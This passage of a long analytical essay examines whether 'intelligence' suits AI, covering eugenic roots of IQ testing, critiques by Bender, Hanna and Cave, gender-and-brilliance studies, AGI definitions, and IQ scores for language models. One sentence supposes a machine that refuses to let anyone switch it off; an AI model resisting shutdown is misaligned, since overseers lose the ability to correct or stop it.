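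Ethical debunking gives everyone a reason to be careful with claims like Brigham's, in addition to the evidence against them. The claim that one software system "solves more kinds of problem" than another does not call for the same caution, because it contains no praise. A system that can write more kinds of computer virus solves more kinds of problem, but that does not make it better. However, when an advertiser calls a system "more intelligent" because it solves more kinds of problem, the word can add prestige that the test results do not support.

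### Continuity

Bender summarises Gebru and Torres as saying that the ideologies behind AGI still rank people by inherited intelligence and disregard the value of people ranked low. Bender and Hanna add that some of AGI's rich backers promote a modern form of eugenics. They quote a 2022 tweet in which Elon Musk called population collapse a bigger risk to civilization than global warming. They also report that Marc Andreessen suggested on a podcast that elites in developed societies should have more children.

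*"The AI Con" Con* replies that the word "eugenics" has lost all meaning if it covers a fear that humanity will dwindle away. That is a fair reply about the tweet, which does not single out any group. Andreessen's suggestion, as Bender and Hanna report it, is closer to Galton's view, since Galton also wanted successful people to have larger families. But neither remark depends on calling machines intelligent, and the continuity version of the argument needs a connection between the attitude and the use of the concept.

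Srinivasan gives an example of such a connection. The historian Samuel Moyn argues that talk of human rights flourished partly because it let powerful countries justify intervening in weaker ones. John Tasioulas objects that this confuses human rights with what people have done in their name. Srinivasan replies on Moyn's behalf that the concept's usefulness to the powerful was no accident, because it helps explain why the concept succeeded.

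To make the same argument about AI, a critic would have to show that people call machines intelligent partly *because* it helps to preserve a racial hierarchy. There are simpler explanations, such as the wish to sell software. The argument is much more plausible for claims about race, since the Pioneer Fund spent decades paying for research that eugenicists found useful. That is a good reason to check such research with unusual care, but it doesn't show which results are wrong. It also gives no reason to doubt a correct count of how many problems each of two AI systems solved, even if the person who counted them was racist.

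### The example of statistics

If a concept were invalid because eugenicists developed it, much of modern statistics would be invalid too. Galton introduced correlation in 1888, using measurements such as people's heights and forearm lengths. Karl Pearson developed the formula for correlation that statisticians still use, and became the first Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London. In a 1925 statistical study, he and a colleague argued that Jewish immigrant children were inferior on average to British ones. Ronald Fisher, who later held the same chair, developed the analysis of variance and much of the theory of experimental design. In the 1930s he campaigned for voluntary sterilization of people then classed as feeble-minded.

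Critics of IQ rely on these methods too. Shalizi used correlations and factor analysis to show how *g* could appear without a general ability. Lewontin's seed example divides variance into genetic and environmental parts, as Fisher did in 1918. A critic who accepts the origin version of the argument would have to give up some of the best arguments against the hereditarians.

Her best answer is that correlation has a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, and intelligence does not:

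correlation = average of (first score × second score)

Here each score is the number of standard deviations by which a person is above or below the mean. Two people with the same data will get the same correlation, whatever they think of eugenics. The formula for IQ is just as exact, but it starts from a raw score, which depends on the questions somebody chose. The Army's Alpha examination asked recruits whether Crisco was a patent medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food product. It was a brand of cooking fat, and a recent immigrant from Sicily had little reason to know that.

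This is a good answer, but it replaces the argument from history with the objection that intelligence lacks an independent definition. That objection would be just as serious if Galton had held no racist views. The history is still useful because it shows critics that prejudice can enter through the choice of questions and the explanation of the results. Defenders can reply that different batteries of tests yield almost the same *g*, so the choice of questions matters less than critics suppose. This reply is strongest when the people tested have had similar schooling, and weakest for a comparison like Brigham's.

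Someone also has to choose the problems used to compare two AI systems, but the tester can publish the list, and anyone who thinks it is unfair can propose another.

The comparison with statistics doesn't answer the contamination version of the argument, because most people would rather not hear that they have a low IQ, and a low correlation doesn't insult anyone.

### No agreed definition

Some critics seem to go further and argue that general intelligence doesn't exist because nobody agrees on how to define it. *"The AI Con" Con* interprets Bender and Hanna this way. It responds that people know things even though philosophers have no agreed definition of knowledge, and gives the example of a defendant who pleads not guilty because nobody agrees on the definition of murder.

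He is right that the inference fails, because a concept can refer to something without having a definition. People referred to water for thousands of years before any chemist could say what it was. A concept can also have a definition and refer to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists could explain fairly clearly what they meant by phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were supposed to release, but no such substance exists.

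Bender and Hanna do not quite make this inference. They write that general intelligence "doesn't have an accepted definition" and that nobody can measure it. They add that OpenAI has suggested letting its board decide when its algorithms have achieved AGI. Bender, writing alone, makes the more careful claim that discussions of AI may be incoherent if they don't provide a working definition "for the purposes at hand".

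The reviewer's reply does not address this claim, and his example of murder supports it. Lawyers have spent centuries defining murder because a defendant's liberty may depend on whether a killing counts as murder or manslaughter. We can manage without a definition in everyday conversation, but if a contract or a law depends on whether a company has built AGI, somebody has to define AGI beforehand, and the company should not be the one to do it.

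*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the field needs a clear notion of intelligence to be coherent, so the lack of agreement about it is more than a "semantic inconvenience". But the field has achieved a good deal without an agreed definition. In *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science*, the physicist Suvrat Raju (2025) accepts that "artificial intelligence" is an ill-defined term that companies use as a marketing label, but he criticises Bender and Hanna for not mentioning that part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to researchers who used AI to make major advances in predicting protein structures. The definition those researchers needed was of a correct structure, which they had.

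Raju's example suggests a more modest form of the objection. Queloz gives Christmas as an example of a concept whose instances have little in common except their history. "Artificial intelligence" may be another, if its many technologies belong together mainly because researchers have funded and published them under one name. AI systems would still exist in that case, and some of them would still work very well.

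### Keeping, redefining or abandoning the word

*Measuring the right thing* (2025) describes *conceptual engineering* as the branch of philosophy that evaluates our words and tries to improve them. It argues that engineers who choose a mathematical measure of fairness are already doing this, because they are partly deciding what should count as fair. A researcher who averages ten tests and calls the result an intelligence score is likewise partly deciding what should count as intelligence.

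Queloz proposes three questions to ask about a concept. The first is whether we still need it. Some social scientists think the concept of honour helped herders deter thieves where there were no police. If so, people with a working police force may need it less. The second question is whether the concept meets the need as well as it could, and the third is whether we object to the purpose it serves.

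For intelligence, the answers depend on who is using the concept. Binet needed to find children who required extra help, and a school psychologist today has the same need. Terman wanted to identify people whose birth rate worried him, and we can reject his purpose without rejecting Binet's. In *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering*, Queloz argues that a history can vindicate a concept if it traces the concept to an important practical need. The history of intelligence testing includes both such a need and sinister motives, so we can't decide from the history alone whether to keep the word. A project at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence similarly describes values in the science of intelligence as both a blessing and a curse, and Binet's concern for struggling children was one of those values.

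People who want to keep the word but make it more precise can follow the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who recommended replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that is similar enough to serve the same purpose and more useful to science. Zoologists did this when they stopped counting whales as fish. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) applies his method to intelligence, aiming for a definition under which "more intelligent" means the same thing whether we compare two people, two AI systems, or a person with an AI system. According to the paper, the word will otherwise stand for two concepts. Scientists may use one word for two concepts, but then they can't compare results about one with results about the other.

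Redefining intelligence is difficult because a new definition limits which evidence applies. A researcher could define a more intelligent machine as one that "solves more kinds of problem". This definition is more precise and works for software, but it concerns breadth, which IQ does not measure. The researcher therefore could not use IQ tests to show that a machine is more intelligent than most people.

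The remaining option is to abandon the word, which even Cave, who criticizes its history, declines to do. Ethical debunking could justify abandoning it in a particular setting, such as a classroom or an advertisement, without showing that every statement about intelligence is false. But a new word can acquire the old associations. "Feeble-minded" was once a clinical term, and so was "mental retardation", which replaced it and also became an insult. In 2010 the United States replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in many federal laws. Anyone who wants to stop calling machines intelligent would therefore do better to describe which problems a system solved, and how often, than to look for another word.

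## Does calling machines intelligent do political harm?

A concept can do harm even if everything people say with it is true. If a company hires only people who strike its managers as brilliant, it may turn away capable women, whether or not IQ tests are sound. Cave argues this way about AI. He treats intelligence as a thick concept and thinks that using it to justify some groups' power over others still affects what we hope for and fear from machines.

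He takes no side on the science of general intelligence, so proof that *g* exists would not refute him. He wants people who discuss AI to notice the values that come with the word "intelligence", but he does not want them to abandon it.

Cave suggests five effects on debates about AI: people overrate intelligence, the technology industry excludes women and Black people, technologists put too much faith in mastering nature, commentators worry too much about professional jobs, and people fear that superintelligent machines will dominate them. He hasn't proved these effects, but he presents them only as lines of enquiry. Some are easier to test than others.

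### Civilization, nature and lawyers

In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". An open letter on AI that repeated the claim collected about 8,000 signatures. Cave thinks the claim is false unless we stretch "intelligence" to cover every human talent. He quotes the psychologist Ian Deary, who writes that intelligence tests do not measure creativity, wisdom, leadership or altruism. Even Galton thought achievement required zeal and hard work as well as ability.

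Hawking's defenders could reply that a product can have several causes. This is true, but it supports Cave's argument. The scientists went on to suggest that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, which can also have causes that more intelligence would not necessarily fix. For example, doctors have had a measles vaccine since 1963, but children still die of measles where nobody vaccinates them.

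Cave also thinks that Europeans came to associate intelligence with technology and the conquest of nature, and that this makes AI look like the answer to climate change. His example is the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis, who spoke of solving intelligence and then using it "to solve everything else". Cave worries that such talk comforts people who ought to consume less. A researcher could test this by asking whether people who expect AI to solve climate change are less willing to cut back on flying or pay more for energy. Cave offers no such evidence. He does cite an estimate that training a single model emitted 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, but that figure came from an automated search for a model's design, which used an unusually large amount of computation, and Google researchers argued in 2021 that the estimate was about 88 times too high.

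Cave is not hostile to technology in general. In a later interview, The Good Robot's *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*, he credits technology with sewers, longer lives and fewer people living in poverty, and says "we mustn't be anti-tech".

Cave's suggestion about jobs has held up less well. He argues that because people associate intelligence with the professional class, they expect "intelligent" machines to replace lawyers and journalists, and they neglect the poor and marginalised people whom automated systems are more likely to harm. He accepts that the worry about professionals may be partly justified. Since he wrote, companies have released language models that draft documents, translate and write code, which gives people a simpler reason to worry about office work. Much of that work is clerical and has little prestige, and most of the people who do it are women. Commentators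 may still pay too much attention to lawyers, but the objection would then be that they overlook other office workers.

### Do fields that prize brilliance exclude women?

Cave has more evidence for his claim about the technology industry. He reports 2019 figures showing that women held just under a third of the technical jobs at Netflix and about a fifth at Google and Microsoft. He suggests that a field that worships intelligence will favour people who are stereotyped as intelligent.

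He relies mainly on a 2015 study in *Science* by Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and two colleagues. They asked about 1,800 academics in 30 disciplines how strongly they agreed with statements such as that top scholars in their field need a special aptitude that can't be taught. Women earned a smaller share of PhDs in fields where academics agreed more strongly, with a correlation of about −0.6. For example, academics in physics and philosophy, which had few women, put more emphasis on brilliance than those in psychology and education, which had many more. The same beliefs predicted the share of African Americans in a field, but not the share of Asian Americans, whom American stereotypes do not portray as lacking talent.

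The economists Ginther and Kahn, in *Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”*, thought that mathematics explained the pattern better. They used scores from the GRE, an examination for applicants to American graduate schools. In the 28 fields for which they had scores, the average mathematics score had a correlation of −0.79 with the share of women, against −0.58 for beliefs about brilliance. When they put the beliefs into a statistical model alongside each field's average mathematics score, its average verbal score and the ratio of the two, the estimated effect of the beliefs fell by two-thirds and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

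Cimpian and Leslie, in *Response to Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”*, objected that the two scores determine their ratio, so a model containing all three cannot separate their effects. They pointed to one of the model's absurd results: if a field's ratio rose by one standard deviation, its share of women would fall by 17, more than 17 times the difference between history and mathematics. They ran 22 other models without this problem, and in all of them beliefs about brilliance predicted the share of women.

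This was a good objection, but it doesn't dispose of the criticism. Ginther and Kahn had also tried a model without the ratio:

| Model with mathematics and verbal scores | Effect of beliefs about brilliance | Effect of mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Ginther and Kahn, fields weighted by number of respondents | −0.32 (not significant) | −0.55 |
| Cimpian and Leslie, unweighted | −0.38 (significant) | −0.63 |
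| Cimpian and Leslie, fields weighted by precision of the beliefs | −0.40 (significant) | −0.60 |

An effect of −0.32 means that if two fields have the same test scores but one believes more strongly in brilliance by one standard deviation, we would expect its share of women to be about a third of a standard deviation lower. The two sides' estimates are close. They reached opposite verdicts partly because they weighted the fields differently, and with only 28 fields that choice can decide whether a result is significant. In all three models, mathematics scores predict the share of women better than beliefs about brilliance do, though the beliefs probably add something. Cimpian and Leslie also note that many people think mathematics requires raw talent. If this puts girls off mathematics, adjusting for mathematics scores hides part of the belief's effect.

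Later research mostly supports the link. Meyer, Cimpian and Leslie (2015), in *Women are underrepresented in fields where success is believed to require brilliance*, found it using the beliefs of the general public instead of academics. Aniko Hannak and colleagues studied academics' careers through their public profiles on ORCID, a registry of researchers. Their university summarized the findings in *Academic fields valuing 'brilliance' less welcoming to women, new analysis shows* (2023). In experiments described in *Gender representation begets gender representation*, women became less interested in a hypothetical degree subject, internship or job when the description said it required brilliance, and men did not. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation across 28 fields, although turning down a hypothetical job has no real consequences.

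Other findings complicate the explanation. In *Beliefs in “Brilliance” and Belonging Uncertainty in Male and Female STEM Students*, physics and mathematics students again put the most emphasis on brilliance, but students in nearly every field tended to reject the idea that success required it. The explanation also assumes that people associate brilliance with men. Li and Bates (2025), in *Boys are smart (and really dull and pretty average)*, report five studies with 737 participants in total. Two of these directly repeated earlier work on the stereotype and did not find it in ten-year-olds, since boys and girls each chose their own sex as the smartest. This result casts doubt on how early and how widely the stereotype takes hold, but it doesn't show whether the adults who appoint professors hold it.

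The other study Cave cites is *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* (2010), for which Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard ran three experiments with 445 people who had managerial experience. Participants read profiles of employees and recommended bonuses, promotions and dismissals. Some read that the company's core values emphasised rewarding merit, and others read about different values. When the company claimed to be meritocratic, participants gave a man a larger bonus than a woman who performed equally well. As Cave reports, Castilla and Benard suggest that working for such a company may make people feel objective and therefore less careful about their own biases.

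The study used imaginary employees, and its finding concerns merit rather than intelligence. A company can reward good work without believing that anyone was born brilliant. If Castilla and Benard are right about the cause, Silicon Valley's belief that it is fair could hurt women even if nobody there ever mentioned intelligence.

None of these studies tested what happens when people call *machines* intelligent. Cave thinks the hype about AI will help keep women out, and the experiments on job descriptions make this plausible. An employer could test this by advertising the same job to half of the potential applicants as building "intelligent systems" and to the other half as building "prediction software", then comparing who applies.

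### Who is afraid of superintelligence?

Cave suggests that anyone raised in a culture influenced by Aristotle's view of natural slaves will expect a superior machine to become the master. He quotes the AI scholar Kate Crawford, who wrote in 2016 that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were "affluent white men". He argues that such men have the most to lose because they have long justified their position by claiming to be more intelligent. People outside this elite might worry less, since supposedly superior beings already oppress them.

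Crawford's remark was about who gets heard. Affluent white men were also the most prominent advocates of building AI, so their prominence doesn't explain why some of them fear it.

Survey results don't support Cave's view that fear of AI belongs mainly to people with a privileged position to defend. In a Pew Research Center report published in April 2025, 22 per cent of American men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 12 per cent of women. The gap was even wider among people who work on AI, at 63 per cent of the men and 36 per cent of the women. If Cave were right, we would expect the men to be more pessimistic than the women.

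But these questions were about AI in general. A woman who expects AI to do harm may be thinking of faked pictures or her job rather than superintelligence. A difference between the sexes also doesn't show whether views differ by race. A fairer test of Cave's suggestion would be to ask people specifically about losing control of AI and compare their answers by sex, race and income.

Even if Cave is right about why rich men are afraid, the danger may still be real, and people can describe it without using the word "intelligence".

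### Likening people to machines

Cave mainly worries that talk of intelligence favours some people over others. Bender (2024), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’*, argues that AI research and marketing also dehumanise people. She defines dehumanisation as failing to see someone as fully human, acting in a way that expresses or implies this, or being treated this way. In her sense, someone is fully human if they have human rights and an inner life and others welcome them as themselves.

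In 2021 she and her co-authors described language models as "stochastic parrots", because the models string words together according to probability without reference to meaning. People then began to ask how they could know that she was not a stochastic parrot. This insult brought her to the subject, and she decided not to talk to anyone who wouldn't take her humanity for granted.

Bender first argues that the metaphor of the brain as a computer makes computers seem wiser and people seem simpler than they are. Citing Baria and Cross, she adds that it encourages a hierarchy in which people value reason above emotion and give more power to those who behave more like machines. One of her examples is an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, who mentioned blind and Deafblind people to show that no particular sense is necessary for forming concepts. He inferred that language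 models might form concepts too. Bender objects that he likened these people, because of their disability, to something obviously not human.

The comparison understandably offends people, but it doesn't meet her definition as clearly as she thinks. Agüera y Arcas's argument depends on Deafblind people having rich concepts. Saying that a person and a machine share one ability does not imply that the person lacks anything else. Doctors compare the heart to a pump without thinking less of their patients. Her objection is much stronger against the claim that people are *nothing but* computers, since that does deny something about them.

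Some experimental evidence supports her worry. Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill reported in 2024 that people who saw social and emotional abilities in machines then regarded other people as less human and became more willing to accept the mistreatment of workers. But the harm came from crediting machines with feelings, which doesn't show that calling a chess program intelligent has the same effect.

Bender lists five other ways AI dehumanises people, and most of them have little to do with the word "intelligence". Technology companies hide the workers who label data and screen disturbing material, and the platforms that employ these workers identify them by number. This would be just as bad if the companies called their products "statistics". The same goes for software that supposedly detects a person's sexual orientation from a photograph.

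Another of her examples does concern the idea of intelligence. Designers tend to give robots white bodies and voice assistants white-sounding voices. Cave and his co-author Kanta Dihal suggest that designers do this because white people associate intelligence, professionalism and power with themselves. This would directly link the old racial hierarchy to AI, but so far it is a hypothesis about designers' motives. The white bodies may have another explanation, since white plastic is also common on appliances such as refrigerators.

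### Values inside definitions of AGI

*Unsocial Intelligence* makes a different political argument, which concerns what people choose to build. Several proposals show how much the value judgements in definitions of AGI differ:

| Proposal | What the system has to do | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Unpaid work |
| Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's "Modern Turing Test" | Turn $100,000 into $1 million in several months | Anything that doesn't make money |
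| Steve Wozniak's coffee test | Go into an average American home and make coffee | Most intellectual work |
| "Levels of AGI", by Meredith Morris and colleagues | Perform a range of mental tasks | Physical tasks |

A machine that cared well for an elderly person at home might get little credit under several of these definitions. The definitions reflect their writers' interests, not a discovery that care matters less than investment.

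Some definitions that are meant to be neutral still involve value judgements. Morris and her colleagues set out to provide a common language for comparing models, but they reject Suleyman's test partly because a machine that pursues money might be dangerous, which is a judgement about which risks matter. They also leave out physical tasks without explaining why.

Under definitions such as Legg and Hutter's, which count only success in achieving goals, a machine that evaluates whether its goal is worth pursuing is no more intelligent than one that simply obeys. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to consider machines that can disagree with their designers. This is a political question, as they say, but a machine that can refuse to help a dictator might also refuse to let anyone switch it off.

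They accept that definitions contain values, but object when experts hide those values or choose them without consulting the people the machines will affect. This position is easier to defend than the claim that AGI is meaningless, and OpenAI could accept much of it, since its charter openly states which work it has in mind.

### Should AGI be the field's goal?

A year later, a larger group went further. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI is a bad goal for the research community, however sincerely people pursue it. They describe six traps. The term makes people think they agree when they don't. Its vagueness encourages experiments whose claims nothing could refute. The term also hides value judgements. Researchers adopt AGI as a goal because of money or luck rather than its merit. The promise of a general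 system lets researchers put off deciding what the system is for. And the cost and ambition of the project shut out other disciplines, small institutions and most of the public.

Their example of luck is the history of neural networks, the basis of today's AI systems. Researchers neglected them for decades, partly because of gatekeeping against unpopular approaches, while companies invested heavily in "expert systems" built from hand-written rules. Because a field that commits entirely to one approach can easily choose the wrong one, they recommend specific goals, a variety of goals and approaches, and a larger role for other disciplines and affected communities in choosing them.

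They consider the alternative of keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better. They admit they cannot rule this out, and credit Morris and her colleagues with avoiding some of the traps. But they think people like AGI because it offers a single grand vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the word "intelligence" has such prestige that even a careful definition would feed the hype.

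The evidence that AGI makes these problems worse is fairly weak. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues show at length that vague hypotheses and the pursuit of high scores are common throughout machine learning. To blame AGI in particular, they would need to compare researchers who pursue it with those who don't. Oddly, they also propose that if the field must have an overarching goal, it should be "the support and benefit of human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI. Their best defence is that this goal's values are explicit, and that we already know how to ask patients or customers whether a product helps them.

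### Health is a value-laden word too

A concept that contains values, such as health, can still be measured, though critics sometimes write as if it can't. Doctors measure health every day, even though calling someone unhealthy means saying that something is wrong with them. *Unsocial Intelligence* itself lists health and well-being as thick concepts.

Health economists even combine the facts and the values in one formula:

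quality-adjusted years = years of life × quality of life (from 0 to 1)

Suppose one treatment gives a patient 10 years at a quality of 0.5, and another gives 6 years at 0.9. The second looks better, at 5.4 quality-adjusted years to the first's 5. But if the patient minds the first treatment's side effects less and rates her life on it at 0.6, that treatment is worth 6 and comes out ahead. Her values can change which treatment ranks higher without changing how long she is likely to live on either one.

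In the same way, someone has to decide whether writing poetry or balancing accounts matters more in a test of AI. Once they have decided, whether a program's accounts balance is a matter of fact. This reply works against anyone who thinks that values make measurement impossible, but not against Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who want people to be open about the choice. The history of medicine supports them. American psychiatrists, who classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, could count cases but were wrong to think that the people they counted were sick.

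Denying machines' abilities can also do harm. Critics rightly publicise systems that fail, such as the image software that labelled Black people as gorillas. But software that recognises every face correctly would let the police identify everyone at a demonstration, and an activist who thinks AI is only a fraud may not anticipate this. Bender's approach covers this danger, because she asks whether a technology could help people spy on or harass others. Her claim that language models understand nothing is less useful here. A program can write a letter that cheats a pensioner out of her savings without understanding it, and she is more likely to be fooled if people she trusts have told her that such programs don't work.

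## Can tests and theories of human intelligence be applied to machines?

The journalist Maxim Lott gives IQ tests to AI models and publishes the results online. In April 2025 he reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 136 on a test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. We would expect a great deal of a person with that score, but it is much less clear what we should expect of o3.

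### What the score means

An IQ is 100 + 15z, where z is the number of standard deviations by which a score is above the human average. Suppose people average 24 out of 40 on a test, with a standard deviation of 5. A model that scores 34 is two standard deviations above average, so its IQ is 130. That means only that it got more questions right than roughly 98 per cent of people. The number also depends on the comparison group. If other models averaged 36 on the same test, with a standard deviation of 2, the same score would give it an IQ of 85 among models.

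Psychologists can infer more from a person's test score than from an AI system's. In studies of many thousands of pupils, IQ correlates with school grades at about 0.5, so we would expect a pupil with an IQ of 130 to get grades about one standard deviation above average. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI systems. Gignac and Szodorai think researchers would need to show that AI test scores predict something valuable, such as gains in productivity or scientific progress. They admit that choosing what to predict will be hard, because people use AI for such different purposes.

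Memory for digits shows why correlations between human abilities may not hold in machines. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. In people, working memory shares about half its variance with reasoning ability, so someone who could repeat twelve digits without practice would probably be good at puzzles too. Any computer can store a million digits, but we learn nothing about its reasoning from that.

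Separate scores on several tests are more informative than a single overall score. In 2024 Isaac Galatzer-Levy and colleagues at Google gave several models three parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test. Most of the models did at least as well as 99.5 per cent of people on working memory and at least as well as 98 per cent on verbal questions. The models that could process images did worse than about 90 per cent of people on visual puzzles. Newer models may well do better with images, but a single IQ score for each of the 2024 models would have hidden its best and worst results.

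### Practice and leaked answers

IQ tests are supposed to be unfamiliar to the people who take them. Gignac and Szodorai illustrate the reason with the Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of 36 puzzles in which people work out which shape completes a pattern. People who retake it some weeks later get about two more puzzles right on average, but research on their eye movements suggests that their test-taking strategy has improved rather than their reasoning. More practice can produce much larger gains. Two students who practised repeating digits for about 250 hours reached 68 and 82 digits, but other researchers found that practice with digits did not even improve people's memory for letters.

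Publishers therefore restrict access to many IQ tests, but AI developers often train systems on large numbers of similar puzzles. One review of this work called the 60 questions in another version of the matrices test too few to train a system on. Programmers can also solve the general form of a puzzle themselves and write the solution into the program, as François Chollet pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A high score for such a program is mostly evidence of the programmer's intelligence. One example is ANALOGY, which Thomas Evans wrote in the 1960s.

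A further problem is that developers train language models on text from the web, which may include the test and its answers. Lott also gave o3 a test that nobody had published online, and its score fell from 136 to 116. Leaked answers could explain a gap of that size, though the second test may instead have been harder for a model.

Changing the questions is a good way to investigate whether a test of human intelligence can be applied to machines. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 did as well as college students, or better, on several kinds of analogy problem. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then rewrote some of the problems using a scrambled alphabet. People still did well, but the scores of GPT models dropped sharply. Webb and colleagues answered that the models were failing to count positions in the scrambled alphabet, and that GPT-4 could solve the problems when it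 was allowed to write and run code to count them. Both sides may be right, since the models could apply an analogy to unfamiliar material, but only with help counting, which people find easy.

### Do the questions measure the same thing?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving a human test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but if it displayed zero, nobody would conclude that the robot was dead. They want researchers to stop treating scores on human tests as measures of human traits in AI, and to design tests specifically for AI instead.

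Psychologists choose and score test questions using answers from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and models aren't part of that population. Comparing people with models is valid only if the test is measurement invariant, meaning that a person and a model of equal ability are equally likely to give any particular answer.

Sühr and colleagues compared people's answers to a personality test with GPT-4's. One question asks how far respondents agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the answers had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so open-mindedness accounted for 36 per cent of their variance. When the researchers put the question to GPT-4 100 times, the loading was 0.25, or about 6 per cent of the variance. The question is therefore a poor measure of open-mindedness in GPT-4, if GPT-4 has such a trait at all.

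This study is limited evidence about IQ tests because it concerns personality. Sühr and colleagues also treated 100 runs of one model as if they were 100 people, which they concede is disputable. They had to drop 18 of the test's 60 questions from the analysis because the model's answers to them never varied.

The Wechsler results are more relevant. People's scores on different mental abilities correlate at about 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, fewer than two in a thousand people at the 99.5th percentile for working memory should be in the bottom tenth for visual puzzles. Several models had this profile, so their scores were probably not produced by whatever makes people's scores rise and fall together.

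Tests written for people also don't check for mistakes that people rarely make. Bar examiners have little reason to test whether candidates make up cases, because someone who knows enough law to pass would hardly ever do so by accident, but a language model can pass the exam and still invent cases. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented.

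Human tests can still be useful for evaluating machines. An employer who wants software to correct spelling can give it a spelling test, because the test is a sample of the work. Sühr and colleagues accept that such tests are useful for comparing models, but they object to inferring that a model with a high score has the trait the test measures in people.

Calibrating a test for AI is difficult too, because it requires a representative sample of AI systems and nobody knows what that would be. One public list included about 4,500 language models, but many were adjusted versions of the same few. Developers also release new models so quickly that a calibration could soon be out of date. However, researchers can experiment on models in ways they can't on people, for example by controlling exactly what a model has learned before they test it.

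### A definition of AGI based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors posted in October 2025, is the most ambitious attempt to apply a human theory of intelligence to AI. It defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in how well it uses them. One co-author, Olawale Salaudeen, also worked with Sühr on the paper against using human tests on AI.

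The definition relies on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It summarises a century of factor analysis in three levels. At the bottom are more than 80 narrow abilities, such as reading speed. Those that correlate strongly form broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, and *g* is at the top. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from one version of the theory and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six, including smell, touch and physical coordination. They arranged the rest into ten domains and made each worth 10 per cent of an "AGI Score":

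| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
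| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the flat shape that folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Multiply three numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the authors' website still gave scores only for these two models. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5 came out in 2025, so 57 per cent is not an estimate of what AI can do now.

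Hendrycks and colleagues start from people because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and because psychologists have spent decades developing tests that isolate particular abilities. They also point out that nearly all the major IQ tests now follow this theory, and that testing abilities separately can reveal a weakness that a system's strengths would otherwise hide. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that because psychologists had already settled the list of abilities, nobody can drop a domain after seeing a model they favour fail it. But the paper distinguishes the theory from the choice of tests and weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues made themselves.

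Those choices affect the score. If we counted the two kinds of long-term memory as one domain and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would score 61 per cent. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses the same theory for another purpose and bases half of its generality score on sensing and movement. A program without a body could not score more than 50 per cent on that measure, however well it reasoned.

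Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90 per cent and still remember nothing from one day to the next, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strength in one domain make up for having no ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues' own comparison of intelligence to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts supports this objection, because averaging the parts' quality is a bad way to judge such an engine. If they had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would have scored zero.

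### Does it matter who devised the theory?

On a podcast episode recorded in December 2025, Hanna and Bender called the attempt to measure intelligence "a eugenic project at its root". Hanna had looked up the psychologists behind the theory. She read out an account of how Cattell mixed eugenics with a religion he invented, called Beyondism, and thanked prominent white supremacists in the preface to his book about it. Cattell and Carroll both signed Gottfredson's 1994 statement, though Horn did not.

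The signatures are some evidence of the two men's opinions, but the statement was about test bias, heredity and group averages, not how many broad abilities there are. That number depends on correlations among test scores, which other psychologists can recalculate. They have also revised the theory, for example by splitting long-term memory into learning and retrieval in 2018. These revisions make it hard to dismiss the theory as a mere expression of Cattell's prejudices. His politics would matter much more if Hendrycks and colleagues had relied on his judgement about which people were superior.

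Bender also says that the theory ranks people by *g*. However, Horn rejected *g*, and some psychologists who use the theory tell colleagues they can ignore *g*, its top level, if they prefer. The AGI Score also differs from *g*. A tester could calculate the score for a single system by adding up its points on tasks, whereas *g* is a pattern in the differences among many test-takers.

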